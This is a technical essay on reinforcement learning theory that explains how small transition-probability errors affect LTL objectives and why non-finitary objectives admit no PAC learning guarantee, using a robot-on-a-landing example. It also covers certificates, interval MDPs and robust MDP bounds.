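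To use the bound with absolute errors, let p_min be the smallest non-zero transition probability in one of the environments, and suppose that no probability differs by more than d, where d is below p_min. Then R is at most d/(p_min − d). Chatterjee's main text has d/p_min, which is too small. For example, if the smallest probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio is 2 and R is 1, but d/p_min is 0.5. His appendix uses the larger expression in one place, and the two hardly differ for small d. Both bounds go to zero with d as long as p_min stays fixed, so the best satisfaction probability is continuous.

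The proof uses a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell that expresses the probability that a process leaves a set of states through a particular exit as a ratio of two sums. Each term is the product of the probabilities of a choice of transitions, one out of each state in the set, that form no cycle. The denominator sums these products over all such choices, and the numerator includes only the choices whose path from the starting state leads to the exit in question.

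Suppose each step from a landing leads to the charger with probability p, to the stairs with probability r, and otherwise back to the landing. The set contains only the landing, and there are two choices without a circle, with products p and r. The probability of ending at the charger is therefore p/(p + r). The probability of staying on the landing does not appear in this formula. Summing over all possible waiting times gives the same answer: p + (1 − p − r)p + (1 − p − r)²p + … = p/(p + r).

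Each product in the formula contains at most |S| probabilities. If every probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + R, each product changes by a factor of at most (1 + R)^|S|. The same bound holds for the numerator and the denominator, so the fraction changes by a factor of at most (1 + R)^(2|S|).

This argument covers leaving a set of states, and Chatterjee uses discounting to extend it to objectives about infinite runs. He treats a discount as a small probability that the process stops at each step, which turns a discounted value into an exit probability. Solan did this in 2003 for a single discount factor, and Chatterjee allows a different one for each state. The resulting bound does not contain the discount factors, so it still holds as they approach 1, when the discounted values converge to the probabilities of satisfying a parity objective. The simulation lemma's bound grows without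 limit as γ approaches 1, because it has 1 − γ in the denominator.

For a learner, it matters more that policies carry over. Chatterjee shows that if two environments share a graph and no probability differs by more than

(p_min / 2) · ((1 + ε/2)^(1/(2|S|)) − 1)

then every deterministic policy that looks only at the current state and is optimal in one environment is ε-optimal in the other, where p_min belongs to the environment in which the policy is optimal. For three states and ε = 0.1, this permits errors of about 0.00004 if p_min is 0.01, and of about 4 in a billion if p_min is one in a million.

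These bounds are pessimistic, but the effect of a small error can indeed grow with the number of states. Chatterjee considers a walk along a line of 2n + 1 places that starts in the middle and stops at either end. If steps left and right are equally likely, the walk ends on the left with probability ½. Raising the chance of a left step by a small ε raises this probability to about ½ + nε, which is 0.55 for n = 50 and ε = 0.001. The general bound allows a change of 0.50, ten times the actual change of 0.05, but both are proportional to the number of states when ε is small.

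For a fixed policy, a tiny new transition can change the long-run outcome completely only if it leads out of a part of the building that the robot would otherwise never leave. A robot on the landing that reaches the charger with probability 0.3 per step would leave the landing anyway, so adding a one-in-a-billion chance of falling at each step lowers its success probability by about three in a billion.

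Since zero probabilities cause the trouble, an owner might try giving every conceivable transition a small positive probability, as some statistical estimators do. Christ and Yannakakis (2022) considered a similar change in *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*, which studies how long a common planning algorithm takes on randomly perturbed MDPs. They point out that if the perturbation also affects transitions of probability zero, every state can follow every other, every policy reaches the target with probability 1, and nothing is left to optimise. They therefore perturb only the transitions that already exist.

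For the robot, such an estimate would imply that every policy eventually reaches the charger and eventually falls down the stairs, so it would be useless for choosing between policies.

### Relative accuracy

The shared graph removes the jump, but a small error can still have a large effect. On the landing with two exits, suppose that p and r are both one in a million, so the robot ends at the charger with probability 0.5. Raising r by 10⁻⁵ lowers this probability to 1/12, or about 0.083, without changing the graph.

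| Value of p and r | Chance of reaching the charger | After adding 10⁻⁵ to r |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 0.5 | 0.49998 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 0.498 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 | 0.001 |

For each positive p and r, a small enough error has little effect on the success probability, but no single error margin is small enough for every p and r. The success probability is therefore continuous but not uniformly continuous. Near p = r, it falls by about 1/(4p) times the error in r, a factor of 250,000 when p is one in a million.

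The owner needs to know the ratio of p to r. If both estimates have a relative error of at most 10% and the true success probability is 0.5, the predicted probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, whatever the size of p. But no fixed number of samples gives this relative accuracy for every p.

At p = r = 0, the robot never leaves the landing, so its success probability is 0. No other value assigned to this case would remove the jump, because the limit depends on how p and r shrink to 0. The success probability stays at one half if p and r remain equal, and at one tenth if r is always nine times p.

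Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study planning when each transition distribution may be any member of a given set. In one of their examples, r = p², so the success probability is 1/(1 + p), which rises towards 1 as p shrinks but drops to 0 when p reaches zero. This shows that a set may have no best member, because the success probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. They use the continuity of the values to prove that this cannot happen when all distributions in a set permit the same next states and the sets include their boundary points.

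The coupling argument shows that the sensitivity comes from a long wait before the robot reaches a place it never leaves. Suppose the charger and the foot of the stairs are such places in both environments. Two coupled runs can then end differently only if they separate before the robot reaches either place. The probability of this is at most e times the expected number of steps until it arrives, so the expected wait replaces the deadline T in the bound. On the landing, the expected wait is 1/(p + r) steps, so the success probability can change by at most e/(p + r).

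For p = r = 10⁻⁶ and an error of 10⁻⁸, this bound is 0.005, and the actual change is half of that. With an error of 10⁻⁵, the bound is 5, which is no restriction. So even when an objective has no deadline, a run's outcome is usually settled by some time, but that time depends on the probabilities the owner is trying to estimate.

The formula p/(p + r) also gives the long-run share of steps, x, that a robot spends upright if its task never ends. Suppose the robot falls over with probability r per step when upright and gets up with probability p per step when fallen. In the long run it must fall as often as it gets up, so xr = (1 − x)p, which gives x = p/(p + r). If p and r are both one in a million, the robot is upright half the time, but raising r by 10⁻⁵ reduces that to about 8%.

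In this two-state chain, the gap between the probability of being upright and its long-run value shrinks by a factor of 1 − p − r at each step, so the average takes on the order of 1/(p + r) steps to settle. Kearns and Singh's bound for average reward depends on this settling time, called the mixing time. Limiting the mixing time rules out chains in which p and r are both positive but extremely small.

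## Why does this rule out a guarantee for every learner, and for which objectives?

The impossibility proof of Yang and colleagues uses only the landing with two exits. In M1, the charger h is on the left and the foot of the stairs q is on the right. M2 is the mirror image. In both buildings, each drive leaves the landing with probability p. As p goes to zero, M1 and M2 approach the same building, M0, in which the robot never leaves the landing. The objective is to reach the charger eventually.

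### No policy is good in both buildings

We can run any policy, with or without memory or randomness, in M1 and M2 side by side, using the same random numbers. Both directions have the same exit probability, so the two robots leave the landing at the same step. Until then they have the same history, so the policy gives them the same action at every step, including the step when they leave. If that last action is "left", the robot in M1 reaches the charger and the robot in M2 reaches the foot of the stairs. If it is "right", the destinations are swapped. The robots eventually leave with probability 1, so with probability 1 exactly one of them reaches the charger. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in M1 and M2 therefore add up to 1.

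Yang and colleagues get the same result by summing over the step at which the robot leaves. Let c_t be the probability that it leaves at step t, and x_t the probability that it was then driving left. The satisfaction probabilities V₁ and V₂ in the two buildings are

V₁ = Σ c_t · x_t and V₂ = Σ c_t · (1 − x_t)

and their sum is Σ c_t, which is 1. For instance, the policy "drive left ten times, then right for ever" reaches the charger with probability 9.6% in M1 when p is 0.01, so it must reach it with probability 90.4% in M2.

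In each building, the best policy succeeds with probability 1, so a policy that is ε-optimal in both must succeed with probability at least 1 − ε in each. These two probabilities would sum to at least 2 − 2ε, which exceeds the maximum possible sum of 1 when ε < 1/2, so no such policy exists. When ε = 1/2, such a policy does exist, because a robot that tosses a coin at every step succeeds with probability 1/2 in either building.

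### The lower bound on samples

We call the learner's record empty if it contains no exit from the landing. Each sample from the landing stays there with probability 1 − p, whatever the direction or building. Samples from h and q always have the same outcome. Each particular empty record is therefore equally likely in M1 and M2, whatever strategy the learner uses to choose its samples.

After an empty record, the learner must output a policy, which is ε-optimal in at most one of the buildings. Let ζ₁ be the probability, given an empty record, that this policy is ε-optimal in M1, and let ζ₂ be the same probability for M2. Then ζ₁ + ζ₂ is at most 1, so the smaller is at most one half.

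As before, the record is empty with probability at least (1 − p)^N. In the building with the smaller ζ, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. A PAC guarantee allows a failure probability of at most δ, so it requires

½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ

Multiplying by 2, taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

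This calculation is generous to the learner, because it counts every record that contains an exit as a success.

| Exit probability p | Samples needed for δ = 0.1 | Samples needed for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 161 | 390 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 3,911 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 million | 3.9 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 billion | 3.9 billion |

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about ln(1/(2δ))/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks. A designer who promised δ = 0.05 and committed to 100,000 samples breaks the promise if p is below about 0.000023. If p is one in a billion, her robot fails in one of the two buildings with almost 50% probability.

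She could not have avoided this by choosing a formula that gives a larger N. M1 and M2 have three states and two actions for every p, so any formula that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions gives the same N for every p, and for some p that N is too small. Yang and colleagues state their theorem for polynomial formulas, but the proof also works for exponential or faster-growing ones. Yang's doctoral thesis, *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (2025), accordingly drops the polynomial requirement from the general definition of a learnable objective.

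The proof places no limit on the learner's computing power or memory, and it lets the learner use a generative model. The learner may even know p and know that it is in either M1 or M2. Knowing p would let it calculate how many samples it needs, but would not reduce that number.

The failure is always in one of two buildings, and which one depends on the learner. For example, a robot that always drives left is optimal in M1 without taking any samples. The theorem shows only that no single learner, with one fixed N, can meet the guarantee in both buildings for every p.

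### How much confidence is left

When δ is one half or more, log(2δ) is zero or positive, so the bound no longer requires any samples. None are needed for this pair, because a learner can toss a coin to choose between outputting "always drive left" and "always drive right". In each building, it outputs the optimal policy with probability one half, which satisfies the guarantee for δ = ½.

The single coin toss takes place during learning, where δ measures the risk. A learner could instead output a policy that tosses a coin at every step. That policy succeeds half the time in each building, so it is not ε-optimal in either for any ε below one half, and a learner that outputs it always fails.

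A learner can combine the coin toss with sampling by taking N samples from the landing, using any exit it sees to work out the right direction, and tossing the coin if it sees none. Its failure probability is exactly ½(1 − p)^N in both buildings, so no better bound is possible for this pair. A learner that uses no randomness has only one possible empty record and always outputs the same policy after it, so in one of the buildings it fails whenever the record is empty. For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, it needs 2,302 samples, while the learner that tosses the coin needs 1,609.

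In their introduction, Yang and colleagues say that a learner "cannot guarantee with any confidence" that it has found near-optimal behaviour. For M1 and M2 alone this is too strong, since the coin toss gives 50% confidence, and they mention this 50% guess when they explain the example. For this pair, the proof shows that for every N and every ε and δ below one half, the guarantee fails for some p, so the learner cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour with more than 50% confidence. In the thesis, Yang changed the wording to "cannot confidently guarantee".

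The stronger wording becomes accurate if the number of actions can grow. Suppose the landing has k directions and there are k buildings, each with the charger in a different direction and stairs in all the others. If the same policy runs in every building with the same random numbers, exactly one of the k robots reaches the charger. The satisfaction probabilities again add up to 1, so in at least one building, a learner with an empty record has at most a 1/k chance of outputting a near-optimal policy. With 100 directions, no learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy with more than 1% confidence. Because k can be arbitrarily large, no positive level of confidence holds for environments of every size.

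If the size of the environment is known, a learner can always guarantee some small probability of being right. When the objective is to reach a target, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| policies of this kind, so a learner that picks one uniformly at random has a probability of at least 1/|A|^|S| of choosing an optimal policy. For ten states and four actions, that is about one in a million.

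### A learner that never stops

A learner that keeps sampling will, with probability 1, eventually see an exit and can then correct its policy. Alur and colleagues' definition allows for this because it limits the total number of bad policies to N but not when they occur. They prove in Theorem 9 that no algorithm meets even this definition for safety objectives.

Their proof uses another pair of buildings. The robot starts in a front room, where it can stay or move to a back room from which it can't return. If the floor gives way in either room, the robot falls into the cellar, and the objective is never to be there. In building A, the front floor always holds, but the back floor gives way with a small probability d at each step. In building B, the back floor always holds, but the front floor gives way with probability d whenever the robot stays there. The robot should stay in the front room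 forever in A and move to the back room immediately in B. Each policy succeeds with probability 1 in the building it suits.

Suppose a policy is ε-optimal in A. A robot that moves to the back room in A is certain to fall eventually, so the policy must keep it in the front room forever with probability at least 1 − ε. In B, the policy is just as likely to keep the robot in front until the floor there gives way. For each step t, the robot therefore falls from the front room at exactly that step with probability at least d(1 − d)^(t−1) · (1 − ε). These bounds sum to 1 − ε over all t, so the policy succeeds in B with probability at most ε. For ε below one half, this is less than the required 1 − ε, so no policy is ε-optimal in both buildings.

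Suppose the learner runs in the limiting building, where both floors always hold, and consider its first 2N + 1 policies. Each is bad for A or for B, so more than N are bad for A or more than N are bad for B. In any run, the learner therefore stays within its allowance of N bad policies for at most one of A and B, and the probabilities that it does this for A and for B add up to at most 1.

The guarantee contradicts this. With δ = 0.1, a learner running in A must stay within its allowance with probability at least 0.9. If d is small enough, the floor also holds throughout the first 2N + 1 steps with probability at least 0.9, so both happen with probability at least 0.8. When both happen, the learner observes only what it could also have observed in the limiting building, where such a run is at least as likely. So in the limiting building, the learner stays within its allowance for A with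 probability at least 0.8. The same argument gives at least 0.8 for B, and the two probabilities add up to at least 1.6. For N = 100,000, a floor that gives way once in two million steps is enough for the contradiction.

The learner in this proof keeps collecting data, and in both buildings it may eventually output only good policies. But no N fixed in advance bounds the number of bad policies it outputs first.

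Alur and colleagues note that a modified version of the proof works for reachability. They also conclude that no PAC algorithm exists for long-run average reward, because a designer can express a safety objective as a long-run average reward.

Their paper first proves a narrower theorem about learners that translate a safety objective into rewards, where each step of the translated environment uses at most one step of the real one. No such translation into discounted reward, or into any other robust objective, ensures that every sufficiently good policy for the rewards is also near-optimal for safety. This rules out translating the objective this way and then running a standard PAC algorithm, but it doesn't rule out learners that work differently. Theorem 9 covers every learner, but it doesn't make the narrower theorem redundant, because the narrower theorem holds even when "sufficiently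 good" may depend on the transition probabilities, whereas N may not depend on them.

### From two objectives to every non-finitary formula

In M1 and M2, "never fall down the stairs" has the same satisfaction probability as "eventually reach the charger", so the lower bound covers both. Theorem 9 does not rule out that other formulas might be easier, because its proof gives one safety objective for which the guarantee fails. Yang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails for each LTL formula that is not finitary.

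A formula judges a run only by its labels, which record the basic facts that hold at each step. An infinite sequence of labels is called a word, and the formula accepts the word if the run satisfies it. Consider a word that begins with a finite piece w_a and then repeats a finite piece w_b for ever, and suppose that the formula accepts it. The word is *uncommittable* if there are finite pieces w_c and w_d such that the formula rejects

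w_a, then w_b repeated i times, then w_c, then w_d for ever

for every number of repetitions i. However long the run has followed the good pattern, the same continuation still ruins it. A word that the formula rejects is uncommittable if the same condition holds with acceptance and rejection exchanged, so that the same continuation always rescues the run.

The formula GF a, where a means that the robot is at a charger, accepts the word in which a holds at every step. If a holds for i steps and then never again, the formula rejects the run for every i, because the robot has been at a charger only finitely often. Here w_a is empty, w_b is a single step with a, and w_c and w_d are each a single step without a. GF a also has an uncommittable rejected word, in which a never holds. If the robot goes i steps without a charger and then stays at one forever, the formula accepts the run for every i.

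| Formula | A good pattern that one continuation always ruins | A bad pattern that one continuation always rescues |
|---|---|---|
| F h | none | away from h, until the robot reaches h |
| G ¬q | away from q, until the robot enters q | none |
| GF a | a at every step, then never again | never a, then a at every step |
| a ∧ X a | none | none |

F h has no entry in the first column because a run that has reached h has permanently satisfied the formula. The formula a ∧ X a ("a holds now and at the next step") has no entries because nothing can change the verdict after two steps. Similarly, no finitary formula has an uncommittable word, because once w_a and the repetitions of w_b together are longer than the horizon H, the continuation can't change the verdict.

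Each uncommittable word supplies the labels for a version of M1 and M2. For GF a, suppose the landing has a charging pad, so that a holds there, and that a also holds at h but not at q. If the robot leaves for h, a holds at every step, so GF a is satisfied. If it leaves for q, a never holds again, so GF a is violated regardless of how long the robot waited on the landing. (Staying on the landing forever also satisfies GF a, but this has probability zero.) Every policy therefore has the same satisfaction probability for GF a as for "eventually reach h", and the lower bound of log(2δ)/log(1 − p) also applies to GF a.

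The pieces of the word can also be longer than one step. Suppose a light must be on at every other step and off in between. The landing then becomes a loop of two places. The light is on in the first and off in the second, and the robot can exit only from the second. The good exit leads to another loop of the same kind, and the bad exit leads to a place where the light stays off. A robot that takes the bad exit sees the light off twice in a row, which violates the objective.

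For the general case, Yang and colleagues replace the landing, the charger and the foot of the stairs with chains of places that end in loops, and they label these with the four pieces of the word. (The paper gives the wrong length for one of the chains when the word is accepted; Yang corrects this in the thesis.) The formula alone determines the number of places, so N is again fixed for any given formula, while p can be arbitrarily small.

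It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. The proof translates the formula into a finite-state automaton that reads the labels one step at a time. Whether the automaton accepts an infinite word depends only on which states it visits infinitely often. Each cycle is therefore either accepting or rejecting, depending on whether the automaton accepts when it repeats that cycle forever.

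Suppose the automaton can't get from any reachable accepting cycle to a rejecting one. If it can't reach an accepting cycle at all, no run satisfies the formula, so the formula is finitary. Otherwise, the automaton is certain to accept once it enters an accepting cycle. A finite stretch of the run then confirms the formula whenever it is true, so the formula belongs to what Manna and Pnueli call the guarantee class, which contains the reachability objectives.

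For a formula outside the guarantee class, the automaton must therefore be able to reach an accepting cycle and go from there to a rejecting one. The uncommittable word consists of the labels on the path to the accepting cycle (w_a), around that cycle (w_b), on the path from there to the rejecting cycle (w_c), and around the rejecting cycle (w_d). The condition holds for every i because the automaton can go around the accepting cycle any number of times before leaving it.

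Swapping "accepting" and "rejecting" in the same argument shows that every formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable rejected word. A formula is finitary exactly when it is in both classes, so a non-finitary formula is outside at least one of them and has an uncommittable word.

Whether a formula is finitary depends on what it means rather than how it is written. For example, "eventually a, or always not a" contains two operators without a deadline, but every run satisfies it, so it is finitary and the learner has nothing to learn.

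### Why finitary formulas are learnable

In Theorem 1, Yang and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every finitary formula there is an algorithm with a PAC guarantee for all environments. They do this by turning the formula into a reward with a deadline.

An automaton can read the labels and determine whether the formula is true by the formula's horizon, H. The learner combines the automaton with the environment, so that each combined state records where the robot is and which state the automaton is in. The reward is 1 when the automaton first determines that the formula is true, and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected total reward therefore equals its probability of satisfying the formula. No reward can arrive after step H, so the learner only has to maximise total reward over H steps, and algorithms with PAC guarantees for this problem already existed.

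Yang and colleagues use one that Dann and colleagues published in 2019. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it needs at most

(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

samples, where |S| is the number of combined states. The transition probabilities do not appear. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which may make the number of samples enormous. But the definition treats the formula as fixed, so this counts as a constant.

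With a generative model, the bound for errors over a fixed number of steps gives a more direct proof. For a deadline of 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the learner only needs to know each distribution over next states to within 0.0005. In a building with three states and two actions, by Hoeffding's inequality, about 30 million samples for each state and action are enough for this at δ = 0.05, or 180 million in total. This holds for every p, in M1, M2 and any other building of this size.

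For the pair M1 and M2, a rare exit matters as much as a frequent one when there is no deadline, but with a deadline, an exit too rare for the learner to find is also too rare to matter. Suppose the robot has to reach the charger within 100 steps. If p is one in a billion, even the best policy succeeds with a probability of only about one in ten million, so every policy is within 0.1 of the best and the learner can't fail. The learner's choice matters only if the best policy succeeds with probability above 0.1, which requires p to be above about 0.001. An exit that likely is easy to find, and for this pair 2,186 samples are enough to meet the guarantee with δ = 0.05, whatever p is.

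### Experiments on the pair

Yang and colleagues also tested how existing algorithms for LTL objectives behave as p shrinks. They combined five published ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA) into 15 algorithms. One task was to reach h in M1. They tried five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, each about 3.2 times smaller than the last, and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the run until their estimate of the probability that the algorithm's policy was ε-optimal, with ε = 0.1, had a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

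For each p, the success probability rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increased. An algorithm that tossed a coin when it had seen no exit would have started at one half. For smaller p, more samples were needed to reach 0.9. Results were similar for the other task, reaching a goal in a grid where the robot often fails to move and some cells trap it permanently.

The proven bound on the number of samples needed for 0.9 success grows in proportion to 1/p, so a tenfold smaller p requires about ten times as many samples. With δ = 0.1, the bound is 16, 51, 161, 509 and 1,609 samples for the five values of p. The paper says that the number of samples needed "grows exponentially" as p decreases. The growth is exponential in the number of zeros after the decimal point, and it looks exponential in a series of experiments where each p is a fixed fraction of the one before,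 but it is not exponential in 1/p. If the requirement doubled each time 1/p increased by 10, going from p = 0.1 to p = 0.001 would multiply it by 2^99, and no algorithm would have finished within 100,000 samples.

The bound is a minimum, and particular algorithms may need many more samples or scale worse. The learner that samples the landing and tosses a coin if it sees no exit matches the bound, so for this pair the number of samples required grows no faster than 1/p. An owner who knew that p was at least 0.001 would need only a few thousand samples. If she doesn't have such knowledge, as Yang and colleagues point out, she can't tell which of the S-shaped curves applies to her robot.

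## Can a learner tell from its own data that it has learned enough?

Under a PAC guarantee, the designer must fix N before the robot starts. She could instead let the robot decide when to stop. In M1 and M2, it could sample the landing until it sees an exit, work out from that exit which direction leads to the charger, and stop. Neither she nor the robot needs to know p to use this rule, which takes 1/p samples on average and never produces a wrong answer, because one exit is enough to tell the two buildings apart.

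A certificate is the learner's statement, after finitely many samples, that its policy is ε-optimal. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) requires the probability that the learner stops and outputs a policy that is not ε-optimal to be at most δ in every environment. A learner that never stops meets this condition, so a useful learner must also stop. In M1 and M2, the waiting robot stops with probability 1.

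### A building with no exit

In M0, where the robot never leaves the landing, every policy reaches the charger with probability 0 and avoids the stairs with probability 1, so every policy is optimal for both objectives. The robot that waits for an exit still samples forever, because M0 has no exit.

No other stopping rule avoids this. If ε is below one half and a learner's certificates are correct with probability at least 1 − δ in M1 and M2 for every p, then the learner stops in M0 with probability at most 2δ. Yang and colleagues prove their theorem for a fixed N, but the 2δ bound follows directly from their argument.

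Let s be the probability that the learner, running in M0, stops within its first n samples. Its record is then empty, and each empty record of at most n samples is at least (1 − p)^n times as likely in M1 and in M2 as in M0. Let b₁ and b₂ be the probabilities that the learner stops in M0 within n samples with a policy that is not ε-optimal in M1 and in M2, respectively. No policy is ε-optimal in both M1 and M2, so b₁ + b₂ is at least s.

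In M1, the learner issues a wrong certificate with probability at least (1 − p)^n · b₁, so this product is at most δ. The same holds for b₂ in M2. Adding the two inequalities gives

(1 − p)^n · s ≤ 2δ

M0 has no exit, so s does not depend on p. Letting p go to zero gives s ≤ 2δ. This holds for every n, so the probability that the learner ever stops in M0 is at most 2δ.

For δ = 0.05, the learner runs forever with probability at least 90% in M0, the building where any answer is right. A learner that uses no randomness has only one possible run in M0, so it never stops there if δ is below one half. The bound of 2δ on the probability of stopping in M0 cannot be lowered. A learner could, with probability 2δ, stop immediately and choose a direction by coin toss, and otherwise wait for an exit. It would stop in M0 with probability 2δ, and because its guess is wrong half the time in M1 and M2, it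 would err with probability δ in each.

The same argument limits how much time a stopping rule can save in M1 and M2. Empty records are no more likely there than in M0, so the learner stops before seeing an exit with probability at most 2δ. If p is one in a million and δ is 0.05, the learner stops within 100,000 samples with probability at most about 20%.

Boone and Tuynman (2025) found a related obstacle for rewards in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*. They study the search for exactly optimal policies in environments where every state can reach every other. In their opening example, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. If θ is exactly 0, the averages tie and the first policy is better because it collects more reward at the start. A learner can eventually recommend this policy if it treats the averages as tied for as long as the data can't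 separate them. But the learner can never certify its recommendation, because no test can establish that θ is exactly 0.

Boone and Tuynman show that a learner with correct certificates can be sure of stopping only in environments that have exactly one Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if no change of action in any state would improve its long-run average reward or, where the average stays the same, the reward it collects relative to that average.

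In their example, the owner could avoid the difficulty by accepting any policy whose long-run average is within ε of the best, because the two averages are almost equal when θ is close to 0. This doesn't work in M0, because in buildings arbitrarily close to M0, one policy succeeds with probability 1 and another with probability 0.

### One-sided certificates

Suppose the robot tries "always drive left" in 1,000 trials of 500 steps each and reaches the charger in 993 of them. By the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, the owner can be 95% confident that this policy reaches the charger within 500 steps with probability at least 0.993 − 0.039 = 0.954. A robot that reaches the charger within 500 steps also reaches it eventually, so 0.954 is also a lower bound on the probability of eventual success. Since no policy can succeed with probability above 1, the trials certify with the same confidence,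 and without any assumption about the building, that the policy is ε-optimal for ε = 0.05.

A learner can search for such certificates in rounds, testing in each round every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. It then doubles the deadline and the number of trials for the next round and halves that round's share of δ, so that the total risk stays below δ. If some policy reaches the charger with probability above 1 − ε, the learner stops with probability 1. It therefore stops eventually in M1 and M2, however small p is, but continues forever in M0, where no trial succeeds.

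When the best policy succeeds less often, a lower bound on a policy's success probability may not be enough to show that the policy is near-optimal. Suppose a building has a lift that takes the robot to the charger with probability 0.6 and otherwise drops it at the stairs. The robot can also enter a side room, which the learner has never seen it leave. The learner can certify that the lift succeeds with probability close to 0.6. But if each step in the room had a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of leading to the charger, entering the room and waiting would succeed with probability 1. The learner would have to rule out this possibility to certify that the lift is near-optimal.

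A learner can't tell from its data alone that it has learned enough, because no finite amount of data can establish an upper bound below 1 on the probability of eventual success. Suppose a building is changed so that every action in every place has an extra probability η > 0 of leading to the charger. Every policy then eventually reaches the charger with probability 1. But for any fixed number of samples, if η is small enough, the extra transitions almost certainly do not occur. The learner would therefore claim an upper bound below 1 with almost the same probability in both buildings, and in the changed building that claim is false. If its bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − δ in every environment, it can make such a claim with probability at most δ.

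If we instead add rare transitions that lead to the stairs, we see that data alone never support a lower bound above 0 on the probability of staying safe forever. The owner can only certify that a policy is dangerous. For example, if 300 of 1,000 trials end on the stairs within 500 steps, she can be 95% confident that the policy eventually falls with probability at least 0.26.

If none of the 1,000 trials ends in a fall, the 3/n formula gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the probability of a fall within 500 steps. That limit may be enough for a robot that works for 500 steps at a time, but it doesn't limit the probability of a fall during an infinite run.

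Certifying near-optimal safety is hard even in M1. The waiting robot could stop at the first exit because its designer knew that the robot would stay at the charger whichever action it took there. Suppose instead that, as far as she knows, one of the two actions at the charger might occasionally send the robot down the stairs. If so, a robot that uses that action forever is certain to fall eventually, while one that uses the other action is safe.

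Two buildings can both be arbitrarily close to M1 and differ in which action is dangerous, so again no policy is ε-optimal in both. The argument for M0 therefore applies to M1, and the learner stops in M1 with probability at most 2δ. For the goal "eventually reach the charger", what happens after the robot arrives does not matter, so the learner can still issue its certificate.

### Intervals computed from data

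A learner that can't certify near-optimality can still report bounds on the optimal value. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, describe an algorithm that maintains a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of reaching a target. The user can stop it at any time, and the interval between the bounds contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Yang and colleagues list such best-effort intervals among the ways to work around their theorem.

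The algorithm subtracts Hoeffding's margin from the frequency of each transition it has seen, which leaves a probability it can rely on. These probabilities add up to less than 1. The algorithm assumes that the remainder leads to certain failure for the lower bound and certain success for the upper bound. It computes each state's bounds from those of the states that follow it.

In an example from the paper, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. The algorithm has tried it five times, reaching the target once and the dead end four times. With an error tolerance of 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the algorithm can rely on a probability of at least 0 for the target and at least 0.32 for the dead end. This puts the target's probability between 0 and 0.68. After 500 samples, the interval narrows to about 0.45 to 0.55.

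Ashok and colleagues acknowledge that the interval's width may stay at 1 forever. They tested the algorithm on 16 benchmark problems for 30 minutes each. Without the number of next states for each action, the width fell below 0.1 on six problems and stayed at 1 on five. On four of those five, the algorithm had not finished its first round of simulations, so the failure may partly reflect the time limit. With the number of next states, the width fell below 0.1 on all 16. On philosophers-3, a model with 956 states, the final width was 1 without this number and 0 with it. Even without the number, the algorithm used some prior knowledge, a lower bound on p_min, to recognise loops that the system can't leave.

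An interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability, uses the data more fully. The owner finds the tables within these ranges that make success least and most likely. Suppose 100,000 drives to the left end at the charger 100 times and never at the stairs. Exact confidence limits, each at 97.5%, put the probability p of reaching the charger above 81 in 100,000 and the probability r of reaching the stairs below 3.7 in 100,000. If the robot always drives left, it reaches the charger with probability p/(p + r), which is about 0.96 for the worst table and 1 for the best. Hoeffding's margin for the same record is about 430 in 100,000, so using it would still give a lower bound of 0.

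If the 100,000 drives show no exit at all, both p and r lie between 0 and 3.7 in 100,000. The robot never reaches the charger under the worst table, which sets p to 0, and is certain to reach it under the best table, which sets r to 0 and p to any positive value. The interval for the probability of eventual success is therefore [0, 1]. More drives without an exit would lower the upper limits for p and r but would not change this interval.

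*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský, 2022) computes such bounds for ω-regular objectives, which are the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can define. They include everything expressible in LTL. In one of the paper's examples, the lower bound is 0.5 and the upper bound is 1. The bounds differ because the run may enter a state that it never leaves under one table, while any positive probability of leaving would make success certain.

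This happens because the ranges do not determine which parts of the environment form end components. An end component is a set of states, together with some of their actions, in which the system can remain forever. Weininger and colleagues handle the problem by treating the unknown probabilities as the moves of a second player. Solving the game gives the lower bound if this player opposes the learner and the upper bound if it cooperates. The bounds are the same whether the second player fixes the probabilities for the whole run or may change them at every step.

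A robust MDP generalises this by allowing any specified set of distributions for each state and action. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, compute the exact worst-case satisfaction probability when linear inequalities define these sets. For a fixed policy, their algorithm finds the end components in which the opponent can keep the run and make the objective fail with probability 1. The worst-case satisfaction probability is one minus the highest probability with which the opponent can make the run reach one of these components. The algorithm computes this value in polynomial time, then improves the policy step by step until it is optimal.

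For the goal of reaching the charger, the landing is such a losing component as long as the range for every exit includes 0. One observed exit to the charger raises the exact lower limit for that exit above 0. The opponent can then no longer keep the robot on the landing if it drives left, and can send it to the stairs only as often as the range for r allows.

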